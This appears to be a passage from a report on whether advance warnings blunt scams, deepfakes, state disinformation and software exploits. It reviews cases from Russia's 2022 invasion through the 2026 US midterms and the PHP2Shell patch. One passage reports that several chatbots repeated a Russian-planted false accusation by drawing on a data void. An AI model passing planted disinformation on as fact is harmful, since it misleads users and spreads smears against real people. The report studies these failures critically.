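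In May 2025, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify one another's identities. Companies can similarly require staff to call back on a known number before they pay. When the attacker uses AI, these rules have an advantage over the other approaches in this section because they don't require anyone to judge whether a voice or face is real. A scammer who perfectly clones a daughter's voice would still need to know the family's word. Genuine callers can pass the check, so these rules also avoid most of the false suspicion that general alarms create.

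| Measure | What the person has to do when the scam arrives | Evidence from fraud in general |
|---|---|---|
| General alert | Remember it and see that it applies | No detectable effect on fraud at a Danish bank |
| Training | Recognise the scam or follow a practised routine | 20% less money lost in Uganda; 1.7 points fewer clicks at a hospital group |
| Alert at payment | Read it and stop | Large sums abandoned, with no comparison group |
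| Code word or call-back | Ask for the word, or hang up and ring a known number | No separate test in these trials |

Code words should work in theory, but people may not use them. A family has to choose the word beforehand and remember to ask for it while someone who sounds like a relative is crying on the phone. The caller can claim to be too upset to remember it. The Danish message told people to check by calling back, but it had no measurable effect. The Ugandan game made people rehearse the same step, checking through a trusted channel, until they could do it under pressure.

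Companies can go further and block payments until someone verifies the request. A call to Intesa's chief executive on a known number would probably have exposed the fake message to Fideuram. If the finance department could not have sent money abroad without that call, the bank would not have had to rely on its chairman remembering a warning.

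## Did government warnings blunt the attacks they predicted?

Governments usually warn everyone at once, so the evidence about official warnings comes from individual cases. Judging each case requires knowing what officials predicted, what happened, what else could explain the outcome, and what anyone measured.

### The disclosures before Russia's invasion

Between November 2021 and February 2022, the American and British governments repeatedly publicized Russia's preparations to attack Ukraine. They started with satellite images of troops near the border, then exposed specific plots. By mid-February they were making disclosures almost every day and had suggested a likely date for the invasion.

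Brookings' *Preempting Putin* (2022), a commentary written before the war, lists the plots that the two governments described. They said Russia had placed operatives to stage an attack on its own forces in eastern Ukraine and had picked a possible pro-Russian leader to install in Kyiv. They also said it was planning a graphic film, with corpses, footage of blown-up buildings, staged Ukrainian military equipment and actors playing Russian-speaking mourners, to give Moscow an excuse to intervene.

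Russia invaded on 24 February, so the main forecast was right and the disclosures did not prevent the war. As far as the public record shows, the elaborate film never appeared, although Russia spread other fabrications. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) mentions false claims that American mercenaries were bringing chemical weapons into Donetsk and Luhansk and that Ukraine had attacked the two breakaway regions.

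The film's absence has several possible explanations. Moscow may have dropped it because few people abroad would believe it after the disclosure, or for unrelated reasons. The plan may also have been less advanced than Washington suggested. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because American officials described the plots in detail without publishing their evidence. According to Brookings, the lack of published evidence led to at least one testy exchange with a reporter.

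The disclosures were meant mainly to expose Russia, and only in small part to help the public recognise fakes. Dylan and Maguire, who study intelligence at King's College London and Leiden University, explain that governments using intelligence to influence outsiders may want to justify their own actions, sway allies, help people protect themselves or expose an adversary. Sometimes open-source investigators and journalists also put pressure on them to speak. Prebunking experiments test whether people can tell true from false, which is a poor measure of success here because the disclosures could have succeeded by changing what a few leaders did.

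The case that the warnings succeeded rests largely on a comparison with 2014. When Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea that year, senior American intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from revealing what it knew, even to NATO allies. Some Western journalists treated both sides as equally credible, and the allies' response was weak and divided. In 2022, the public was warned about Moscow's story before hearing it. Four days before the invasion, President Biden said that the aim of the warnings was to "remove any reason Russia may give to justify invading Ukraine".

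Germany's position also changed during these weeks. In December, the new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, still described the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia as a "private economy project". By mid-February he was warning of "serious consequences" and dismissing Russia's claim of a genocide in eastern Ukraine as "ridiculous". When Russia falsely announced that it was withdrawing troops from the border, American and allied officials used intelligence to expose the claim, which would otherwise have given hesitant governments a reason to wait.

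However, France heard the same public disclosures, and French officials indicated almost until the eve of the invasion that no attack was coming. Their analysts thought Russia was bluffing, could not examine the American and British sources, and distrusted the motives of an effort partly designed to influence France. The head of French military intelligence later lost his job over the mistake. Germany also took its biggest steps late. Scholz did not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline or change the policy against sending weapons until Russia had recognised the breakaway provinces and invaded. The invasion itself explains the allies' unity more simply than the warnings do.

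Several other things changed at the same time. CIA director William Burns privately told Putin in November 2021 that Washington knew what Russia was doing. American and British agencies shared far more secret intelligence with their allies than in 2014. Western governments threatened heavy sanctions and sent Ukraine security assistance, and commercial satellites let independent analysts see the build-up. The comparison with 2014 is weak for these reasons, and also because Russia could partly deny a covert operation in Crimea but could not hide an army with field hospitals and bridging units.

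Dylan and Maguire conclude that the disclosures failed as a deterrent. They leave the question of whether the disclosures disrupted any plan to future historians with access to Russian sources. They also suggest that Western officials may have changed their main aim from deterring Putin to winning the argument about who was to blame. That would make the campaign harder to evaluate, because officials who failed at the first aim could claim success on the second.

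The evidence in this case is mostly officials' statements and shifts in government policy. Countable actions, such as expulsions, would be firmer evidence. After Russian agents tried to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Britain used public and private intelligence to persuade partners to act, and they expelled 153 Russian intelligence officers. However, Britain was exposing an attack that had already happened.

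The disclosures probably made Russia's pretexts less useful in the West, because governments could point to a prediction that had come true. The same can't be said of audiences in Russia, where the Kremlin also needed a justification and controlled most of the news.

The warning that Russia would invade Ukraine was accurate, came months ahead and was repeated daily, but many people doubted it. Dylan and Maguire write that many inside and outside Ukraine played down the threat, and that many others remembered the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003. The invasion removed some of that doubt. When Ukraine's government warned on 2 March about a fake surrender, Ukrainians had just seen a more surprising official prediction come true, which may have made them readier to believe the new warning.

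### Ukraine's fake surrender

The Ukrainian warning was much narrower than the American ones because it specified both the speaker and the message. A government communications centre posted it on Facebook for soldiers as well as civilians (Hendrix 2022, *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website*). According to CyberScoop, soldiers were warning one another on Telegram the same day, so the warning could also reach people who didn't follow official accounts.

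On 16 March, hackers put the predicted video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 and a false caption on its live broadcast. The channel announced the hack on Telegram. Zelensky quickly released a short video in reply, saying that if anyone should lay down their arms, it was the Russian military. Later that day, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had removed the deepfake and alerted other platforms.

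There were other reasons why the fake failed. The head sat wrongly on the body, and the voice was not Zelensky's. One journalist said it sounded Russian. The message was also implausible, because Zelensky had spent three weeks publicly refusing to give in.

These flaws make the case a poor test of the warning, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a Ukrainian viewer thought at the start of March that there was a 2% chance of a genuine surrender broadcast in the coming weeks and a 2% chance of a fake one. If a flawless video then appeared, the viewer should think it equally likely to be real or fake. If the viewer had instead believed the government's warning and raised the chance of a fake to 40%, the odds would be 40 to 2, and the viewer should be 95% sure the video was fake.

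Noticeable flaws also raise the odds that a broadcast is fake. If a wrong voice and a misplaced head were 20 times as likely to appear together in a fake as in a genuine broadcast, noticing both would multiply those odds by 20.

| How sure the viewer should be that the video is fake | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless fake | 50% | 95% |
| Crude fake | 95% | 99.8% |

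The warning adds 45 percentage points of confidence when the fake is flawless and about five when it is crude. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, a warning can add less when the fake is more obvious. It can also add less when the message is implausible. A viewer who put the chance of a genuine surrender at 0.2% rather than 2% should be 91% sure, without any warning, that even a flawless video was fake.

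President Zelensky's reply also limited the time in which the warning could matter, because viewers who saw him deny the video no longer needed to remember a Facebook post from two weeks earlier. The warning would have been most useful to people, such as soldiers with a poor connection, who saw the fake before the denial or saw only the caption on television.

But the prediction may partly explain why the reaction was fast. A government that expects a particular fake can decide beforehand who will answer it and where. The public warning may also have helped journalists and platforms recognise the video sooner, even if few ordinary viewers remembered it.

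The evidence that Ukrainians rejected the video comes from observers who saw people mocking it online. People who believed it or were unsure had little reason to say so. Shane Huntley, who led Google's Threat Analysis Group, suggested the episode might show how aware people were of fake videos. Some experts CyberScoop interviewed disagreed because the video was not a typical deepfake. The warning probably helped, but its effect on viewers was likely small. A convincing fake of a less famous commander, with nobody ready to reply, would be a much better test of whether warnings work.

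### Did people begin to doubt real footage?

In the calculation above, a viewer who believes the warning would also be 95% sure that a real surrender broadcast was fake, but no such broadcast was coming. A larger worry is that talk of deepfakes makes people doubt footage of other events.

Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of doubt in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a thematic analysis of 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation in the tweets came from people who called genuine footage a deepfake. Some users believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them.

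The study shows that people did dismiss real footage in this way, but it doesn't show how often. The researchers collected only tweets about deepfakes, so they could not say what share of all viewers had such doubts. They also could not separate the effect of Ukraine's warning from the effects of the fake itself, worldwide news coverage or years of earlier alarm about the technology. Many of the people tweeting had probably never seen the warning, and general alarms like those in the earlier experiments are more likely to cause such doubt than a warning about one speech.

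### The American election notices of 2024

Election warnings are usually vaguer than Ukraine's. Before the 2022 midterm elections, the FBI and CISA (2022) published a notice on how foreign actors spread false information, including false reports of hacking. In it, they also stated that they had no information suggesting that any cyber activity had prevented a registered voter from casting a ballot. That statement gave voters a fact to weigh against later rumours, the kind of message that worked best in the election experiments by Carey and colleagues.

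By autumn 2024 the agencies were responding to individual fakes, working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies. In a joint statement on 25 October, ODNI, FBI and CISA (2024) blamed Russian operatives for a video that seemed to show someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump, and said they expected more such material. About a week later another fake appeared, in which a supposed Haitian immigrant claimed to have voted several times in Georgia.

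The agencies' prediction was correct but easy to make. Researchers attribute the ballot video to a Russian operation they call Storm-1516, which stages videos with actors and pays influencers to spread them. Anyone who had followed the operation could expect another video within days. The agencies did not say what the next one would show, so viewers still had to judge for themselves whether it was real.

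Other predictions were too vague to check. In another joint notice from the 2024 campaign, CISA and its partners wrote that Iranian actors "may also seek to create fake media content" to suppress voting or stoke violence. That statement would not have been wrong whether or not a fake appeared. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick", which ties phrases such as "highly likely" to a scale of probability. If the American agencies had given a probability and a date for the Iranian threat, people could later have checked how accurate their forecasts were.

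*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports on a classified assessment finished in 2025. The agencies concluded that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, but found no evidence of successful interference. Officials use "interference" for tampering with the voting itself, such as altering registers or counts, and "influence" for attempts to sway voters. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that the fakes changed some voters' minds.

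It doesn't show that the notices stopped interference either. American assessments of the 2020 and 2022 elections reached similar conclusions but gave a different reason. According to them, foreign governments had given up on hacking election systems because it was technically daunting and they thought influence campaigns worked better. A warning could not have deterred governments that had already given up.

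### The 2026 midterms

EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reports that the FBI and CISA issued an alert to election officials, campaigns and voters on 16 October 2026. The agencies warned that criminals could use AI to write convincing emails and texts that appear to come from election authorities or campaigns, in order to steal passwords and personal data. They advised people to verify the sender, avoid unfamiliar links and not share their passwords.

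Four days later, a different kind of attack began with two videos on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), a new account with few followers posted them, and 15 accounts that a researcher identified as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos, and others directed it at politicians and journalists. One video got about 857,000 views in 24 hours. X suspended the original account and one of the large ones within two days.

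Earlier public warnings mentioned Russia, though the 16 October alert, as EconoTimes reports it, did not. In early September, a volunteer-style monitoring project called Bot Blocker warned of AI videos in which fake versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher told people not to vote for Democrats. Later that month, NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that cited American intelligence assessments of a new Russian campaign using AI-generated disinformation. On 21 October, the day after the Talarico videos appeared, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, told reporters about a classified report on the subject.

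Newspapers, volunteers and opposition politicians thus told the public much of what the intelligence agencies knew. A statement from the agencies might have carried more weight with Republicans, who had least reason to believe a warning from Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that Himes and Warner also said the agencies had found no proven Russian attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks. Their statement covers only Russia, so it doesn't show whether criminals sent the phishing messages that the FBI and CISA had predicted.

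The type of accusation was predictable. In 2024, Storm-1516 had spread a similar false claim of abuse about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks the operation, told NPR that it had used the same tactics in half a dozen European countries in the previous six months. NPR names France and Germany among the targets in 2026. Given that record, an official could have told voters in September to expect a fabricated accusation of sexual misconduct against a Democratic candidate close to the vote, perhaps with a supposed witness on video. Such a warning would have resembled Ukraine's far more than a general notice about foreign influence would.

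A specific forecast could also have reached chatbots. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by the former head of the federal centre on foreign influence, reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard asked chatbots about Talarico almost a day after the videos appeared. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false accusation. They drew on the Russian material because little reliable text about the accusation existed yet, which researchers call a data void. A published warning that described the expected fake would have put at least one trustworthy page online before the attack, but nobody has tested whether chatbots would have used it.

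Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won the seat and that AI-generated campaign adverts don't seem to have moved voters elsewhere. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might lie in deeper divisions and lost trust. Talarico's win doesn't show that the fake had no effect, let alone that warnings defeated it. Democrats outperformed the polls across the country and won both chambers of Congress, so he could have lost some votes to the smear and still won.

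The view counts are also a poor measure of harm. Meduza cites Bloomberg's finding that posts by Russian bots on X get up to 200,000 views within an hour, then stop gaining views and attract almost no likes or reposts, because the views come from fake accounts. Some views of the Talarico videos may also have been fake, although the large accounts that shared one of the videos had real followers.

Researchers interviewed by NPR also expected a wave of false claims about voting and ballot processing around election day. Such claims did circulate, but the most prominent ones started from real problems. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, a review by a company that monitors harmful content online, reports that thousands of accounts claimed power cuts and machine errors at polling places were deliberate. A warning about deepfakes does not help with those rumours, because the problems were real and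 only the explanation was false. Facts about what officials do when a machine fails would have been more useful.

The rumours faded quickly. Open Measures links this to President Trump telling the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. If that is right, one statement by Trump, whom the rumour-spreaders trusted, did more to quell them than any agency notice, much as statements by Republican officials did in the experiment by Carey and colleagues. Trump later posted doubts about voting machines, but they did not gain wide support online or lead to street protests.

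### Less contact with the states

The Trump administration had also scaled back work against foreign disinformation in elections, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026) reports that states and companies were getting less federal help before the midterms. Congress may have fared better. Warner and Himes described improved access under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to DiMolfetta's later article, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026).

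Contact with the states matters because elections are run locally. The 2024 video of torn ballots concerned Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and the county's own officials were best placed to say that the ballots were fake. Local officials can reply faster if a federal agency has told them what to expect. A private message to a few hundred election offices also avoids making millions of voters suspicious.

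The calm vote in 2026 does not prove that this contact was unnecessary, just as the calm result in 2024 does not prove that the notices worked. Between the two elections, the amount of federal help changed, but so did the party in power, the methods of the Russian operation and the losing side. An election in which the president had refused to accept the result would have tested the states' preparations much harder.

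A leader's public warning can also serve the leader's own interests. In a televised address in July 2026, Trump warned that foreign powers could attack American election systems and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election. Voters who suspected a political motive had a reason to discount later warnings, even accurate ones.

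### Measuring how far a fake spreads

Researchers have found a way to measure how much attention a fabricated story receives, which could show whether a warning reduces that attention. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview two of the Clemson researchers who tracked 11 Storm-1516 stories about Zelensky's supposed corruption over a year and a half. The stories claimed, for example, that Zelensky had bought a yacht and a Bugatti and that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

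Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelensky. The researchers could therefore count posts on X and calculate, for each story,

share of attention = posts that mention Zelensky and the word ÷ all posts that mention Zelensky

Before a story appeared, its share of the conversation about Zelensky was close to zero, so the researchers could attribute most of the later rise to the story. In the week after release, the stories made up about 8% of that conversation on average. Linvill argues that Russia is often trying to change what people talk about, and that politicians can mistake a loud conversation for public opinion.

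The figure measures how much attention the story got, not whether people believed it. Posts that mock the yacht story contain the same word as posts that spread it, so a warning that led thousands of people to ridicule a fake could even raise the share. To evaluate a warning, researchers would need to read a sample of the posts and separate those that repeat the claim from those that reject it.

With that addition, they could compare stories that officials had predicted with stories that officials had not. For a fair comparison, officials would have to choose at random which stories to warn about. Before an election, analysts might list 20 fabrications they expect, publish warnings about ten drawn at random, and track all 20. Only some would appear, so a single election would probably give too few cases, and analysts would need to repeat the exercise over several. Officials would also have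 to accept keeping ten of their forecasts from the public, although they could still share those with state election offices and platforms that had agreed not to publish them.

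## Do early security warnings get systems fixed before they are attacked?

Security warnings are easier to evaluate than warnings about propaganda, because researchers can scan the internet and count the repaired machines. Two controlled experiments found that emailing the people responsible for vulnerable machines led to more repairs, many more in one experiment and slightly more in the other. Neither measured how many break-ins the emails prevented. Attackers have also become faster since then. In July 2026, they began attacking WordPress websites about 90 minutes after a security fix came out.

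### From discovery to attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code or a method for using it. Usually, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker writes a fix, called a patch, and releases it with a security advisory, which describes the flaw and how to fix or contain it. Telling the maker first and the public after an agreed delay is called coordinated disclosure. Someone then publishes an exploit, attacks spread, and owners install the patch over the following weeks.

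Events often don't happen in that order. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues reconstructed what happened in 2014.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | A Google employee finds the flaw, and Google repairs its own servers |
| 31 March | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, hears privately and repairs its servers |
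| 1 April | Google tells the OpenSSL project |
| 2 April | A security company, Codenomicon, finds the same flaw independently |
| 7 April | OpenSSL releases the patch and an advisory |
| 8 April | Potential attackers are scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours |
| 9 April | 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular are still vulnerable |
| 28 April | Researchers start emailing the operators of machines that are still vulnerable |

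A warning issued before a patch exists gives people more time but nothing to install, and it may alert attackers too. A warning issued with a patch starts a race between owners installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw. Cloudflare had a week's notice of Heartbleed, while the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, learned of it with everyone else. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before 7 April, so for most owners the race began with the public announcement.

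All but five of the 100 most popular sites had patched within 24 hours. Patching elsewhere levelled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after the announcement, 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. By then the flaw had been in the news around the world, so more publicity was unlikely to reach the owners of the remaining sites.

### Emails to the owners of vulnerable machines

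Durumeric and colleagues then emailed operators directly. A scan on 24 April had found 588,686 vulnerable machines. The team excluded embedded devices, such as network equipment, because their owners probably had no way to patch many of them. It also excluded the machines of two organisations that did not manage them directly. For the remaining machines, about 150,000, the team looked up the address each network publishes for abuse complaints. It randomly split these contacts in half and emailed the first half on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide.

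| Contacts who had begun to patch | Emailed on 28 April | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the contacts who had received the email were 47% more likely to have begun patching than those who had not, a gap of 12.7 percentage points. Patching later levelled off at about 57% in both halves, but by then everyone had received an email, so this doesn't mean the emails only brought forward repairs that would have happened anyway.

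The measure makes the emails look somewhat more effective than they were. The team counted a contact as patching once it had repaired at least one machine on its list, so an operator who fixed one of 200 machines counted the same as one who fixed them all.

The emails seem to have worked where three weeks of news had not because they listed particular machines. All seventeen recipients who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some repairs. Most often, they explained that they did not control the remaining vulnerable machines or that their own scans must have missed them. The sample is small, and these were operators who had written back to thank the team, but the explanation fits the rest of the evidence.

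A larger experiment two years later had a weaker result. For *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues began emailing warnings to the owners of vulnerable websites in January 2016. The experiment covered 43,865 sites with known, already patched flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites. It also covered 925 popular sites with flaws that the team had found itself and that, as far as it knew, the owners had never heard of. The team randomly divided all the sites into five groups, sent warnings about the sites in four of them, and followed up with two reminders. The table shows how many sites were no longer vulnerable about a month later.

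| Who received the email | Known WordPress flaws | Previously unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| General addresses such as info@ or webmaster@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The registered owner of the web address | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| National response teams and other coordinators | 25.9% | 16.8% |

For the WordPress flaws, the emails added only about 2.5 percentage points, because nearly a quarter of the sites in the control group stopped being vulnerable anyway, mostly through routine WordPress updates. For the unknown flaws, the emails raised the average from 2.2% to 12.6%, because no update existed and an owner who didn't hear from the researchers was unlikely to learn of the problem. Part of that gain was luck, since nine of the sites shared a faulty component that its supplier repaired on a single day, and none of the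 nine was in the control group. Without them the average would be about 11.4%, about five times the control group's rate.

Most of the loss came before anyone could read the warning. Of 35,832 reports sent, Stock and colleagues could confirm that 2,064, or 5.8%, had arrived. When a site's owner did read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Multiplying the two, as in the voice-clone example at the start, gives

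0.058 × 0.40 = 0.023

or 2.3 points, close to the 2.5 points that the emails added for WordPress. The match is partly a coincidence, since some of those readers would have updated anyway and other owners probably read the email without opening the full report. But it suggests that delivery was the main obstacle. Half of the messages to general addresses for WordPress sites bounced, for example. After the campaign, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

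Contacting a coordinator or hosting company did not solve the problem, although both routinely deal with security complaints. No channel did significantly better than all the others. One hosting company threatened to sue the university, and others told their customers they would take the sites down unless the owners repaired them quickly.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, compared ways of writing to thousands of network operators about other weaknesses, such as industrial control systems exposed to the internet. They varied whom they contacted, how much detail they gave, whether they linked to a website with more information, and whether they translated the message. Writing directly to the network's registered contact and putting the details in the message itself worked best. Even so, most recipients did nothing, and many who acted repaired only some of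 their machines.

Repeating the message did not produce more repairs, whereas reminders restored some of the fading effect in the experiments on scams and misinformation. People can forget a warning by the time they have to recognise a trick weeks later. A network operator who did not act on the first email more likely lacked the time or authority, or the email went to the wrong inbox, and sending it again would not solve any of these problems.

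### CISA's direct warnings

CISA runs two programmes that warn individual organisations. It announced one of them, the Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot, in March 2023 (CISA, 2023). Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them. Staff check systems at hospitals, schools, utilities and similar bodies for flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use, then notify the owners.

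In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 notices. Greig reports in *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* that owners then patched, shielded or disconnected 852 of the vulnerable devices, or 49%. Government bodies, including schools, received 641 of the notices, and healthcare organisations received 440.

The 49% of devices dealt with after CISA's notices looks better than the rates in the experiments, but it has no control group. Without any email, 27% of the Heartbleed contacts began patching within eight days, and 23% of the WordPress control sites became safe within about a month. If owners would have dealt with 25% of the devices anyway, the notices caused about half of the repairs. CISA could measure the effect as Durumeric and colleagues did, by delaying a random half of each week's notices by some days and comparing the two halves.

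CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* reports that organisations using the agency's free scanning service typically reduce their exposure by 40% in the first year. Organisations that sign up had probably already decided to improve, so the scanning may not account for the whole reduction.

The Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative warns victims much closer to the moment of harm. When security researchers and companies tell CISA that criminals have entered a network and are preparing to steal or lock its data, CISA contacts the victim. Dave Stern, who ran the programme, described it to the security training body SANS in August 2025. DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, writes that staff can reach a victim in under an hour and usually make contact the same day. Intruders can take full control of a network eight or nine minutes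 after getting in, but they still need time to steal or lock files. Some recipients suspect that the call from CISA is a scam.

By then the programme had sent more than 4,300 notifications, and CISA estimated that they had saved victims over $9 billion, including the costs of disruption, emergency response and lawsuits. That is about $2.1 million per notification. The estimate depends on how many attacks would have succeeded without the call, which nobody observed, and some victims would surely have caught the intruder themselves. If, for illustration, half of the warned organisations would otherwise have suffered an attack and the call saved half of those, each prevented attack would have had to cost its victim about $8.4 million to reach the total. Any estimate of this kind relies on some such assumption.

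Greene makes a more concrete claim in *Key Cyber Initiatives from CISA*, that early alerts saved at least 154 healthcare organisations from encryption in 2023. A count of named victims who found and removed an intruder after a call is better evidence than a dollar total, but it doesn't show what the intruder would have done without the alert. CISA could reasonably test notices about unpatched machines by delaying some at random, but this would be hard to defend when criminals are already inside a hospital's network. For those cases, it could instead compare victims it reached in time with those it tried and failed to reach, allowing for the likelihood that organisations with outdated contact details also have weaker security.

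According to Cybersecurity Dive, Stern was the only employee who sent the programme's notifications, and he resigned on 19 December 2025 rather than accept a forced transfer to the emergency management agency, FEMA. A CISA spokeswoman said the programme "has not stopped", and one source said several employees were preparing to take over. Others said the tips came from private researchers who trusted Stern personally and were now reconsidering how they dealt with CISA.

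It is unclear how well CISA's notifications work in 2026. CISA as a whole has less capacity. In September it ended six free assessments for critical infrastructure operators because of workload (Geller 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). In October, as it rebuilt after staffing cuts, it announced plans for a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). If private researchers send fewer tips, the number of notifications will fall however many staff CISA assigns. The 2,100 notifications sent in 2024 are a useful baseline for comparison.

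### A warning months ahead of the exploit

In May 2019, before any attack existed, Microsoft publicly warned that criminals were very likely to write an exploit for BlueKeep, a flaw it had patched in the feature that lets people control a Windows computer remotely. Because an attack could spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything, Microsoft compared the danger to WannaCry, the ransomware worm that had hit hospitals and companies around the world two years earlier. It also released patches for old versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Microsoft repeated the warning two weeks later, and the US National Security Agency issued its own in June.

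BitSight, a company that rates other firms' security, counted 972,829 exposed computers on 31 May and 805,665 on 2 July, a fall of 17% at the height of the publicity. There is no count from before the first warning and no unwarned group to compare with. Some computers would have dropped off the list anyway, as owners replaced them or installed routine updates. Among the unwarned WordPress sites in the experiment by Stock and colleagues, a larger share became safe in about the same time, although WordPress is easier to update than an old Windows server.

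The warning gave people plenty of time to install the patch. A working exploit became public in early September, 115 days after the patch's release, and the first widespread attacks came in November. These attacks installed cryptocurrency-mining software but did not spread by themselves, and the worm that Microsoft had feared never appeared.

The outcome probably had more to do with the unreliable exploit, which often crashed the machines it attacked, than with the warning. The number of targets fell by one-sixth, but hundreds of thousands of exposed computers remained in July, more than enough for a worm to spread through. Owners who patched in those months did remove their own risk, and even slow repairs were worthwhile because the attacks came so much later.

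### Patches announced in advance

A software project can also announce an important patch in advance without describing the flaw. Owners can then find out which of their machines run the software and schedule staff for the release day, while attackers learn very little.

In October 2014 Drupal, another program for running websites, released a patch without advance notice, and automated attacks began within hours. Its security team later told owners to assume that criminals had broken into any site they hadn't updated within seven hours. When Drupal found another very serious flaw in March 2018, it announced the patch a week ahead and warned that exploits might follow within hours or days of the release. Widespread attacks began only about two weeks after the patch, when researchers published an analysis of the flaw.

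The notice can't explain the better outcome in 2018, because attacks were delayed by the time attackers took to work out an exploit. In June, over two months after the release, a researcher still found more than 115,000 vulnerable sites, although the notice should have led more owners to patch before the attacks began.

In October 2022, OpenSSL gave a week's notice of a patch for a flaw it rated critical, its highest category. By the time it released the patch on 1 November, it had lowered the rating to high because the flaw was harder to exploit than it first thought. The flaw affected only the newest generation of OpenSSL. Organisations that spent the week listing where they used OpenSSL ended up with a more useful inventory, but the warning had alarmed them more than the flaw warranted.

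The most recent large case concerns PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of the problem in 2024, but the security team could not agree on a fix, and nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a practical exploit, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The foundation had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, the AI model that Anthropic uses in its Project Glasswing.

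The patch took another 71 days. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' official identifiers leaked online. PHP then announced on 20 October that it would release fixes for two critical flaws the next day. The notice urged users to "prepare now" and withheld all details (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The project also said it might release the fixes earlier if the details leaked or attacks began.

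Attackers had in fact begun trying to exploit the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, on 17 October, four days before the patch, and mass activity started soon after the patch, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Later in the month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported some successful attacks but no large wave.

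It is unclear whether a day's notice helped, because attackers' technical difficulties are enough to explain why little happened, as with BlueKeep. In the second week, security practitioner Adrian Sanabria hoped that the hype had won technical staff the support they needed to patch critical systems. But the same post gives a simpler reason for the calm. The flaws were very hard to exploit, and none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. The firms that had working exploits kept them private.

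The notice could not help some owners. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which follows the repairs hour by hour, reports that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. Owners using those versions would have to upgrade, which can mean rewriting parts of a website, and a day is far too short for that.

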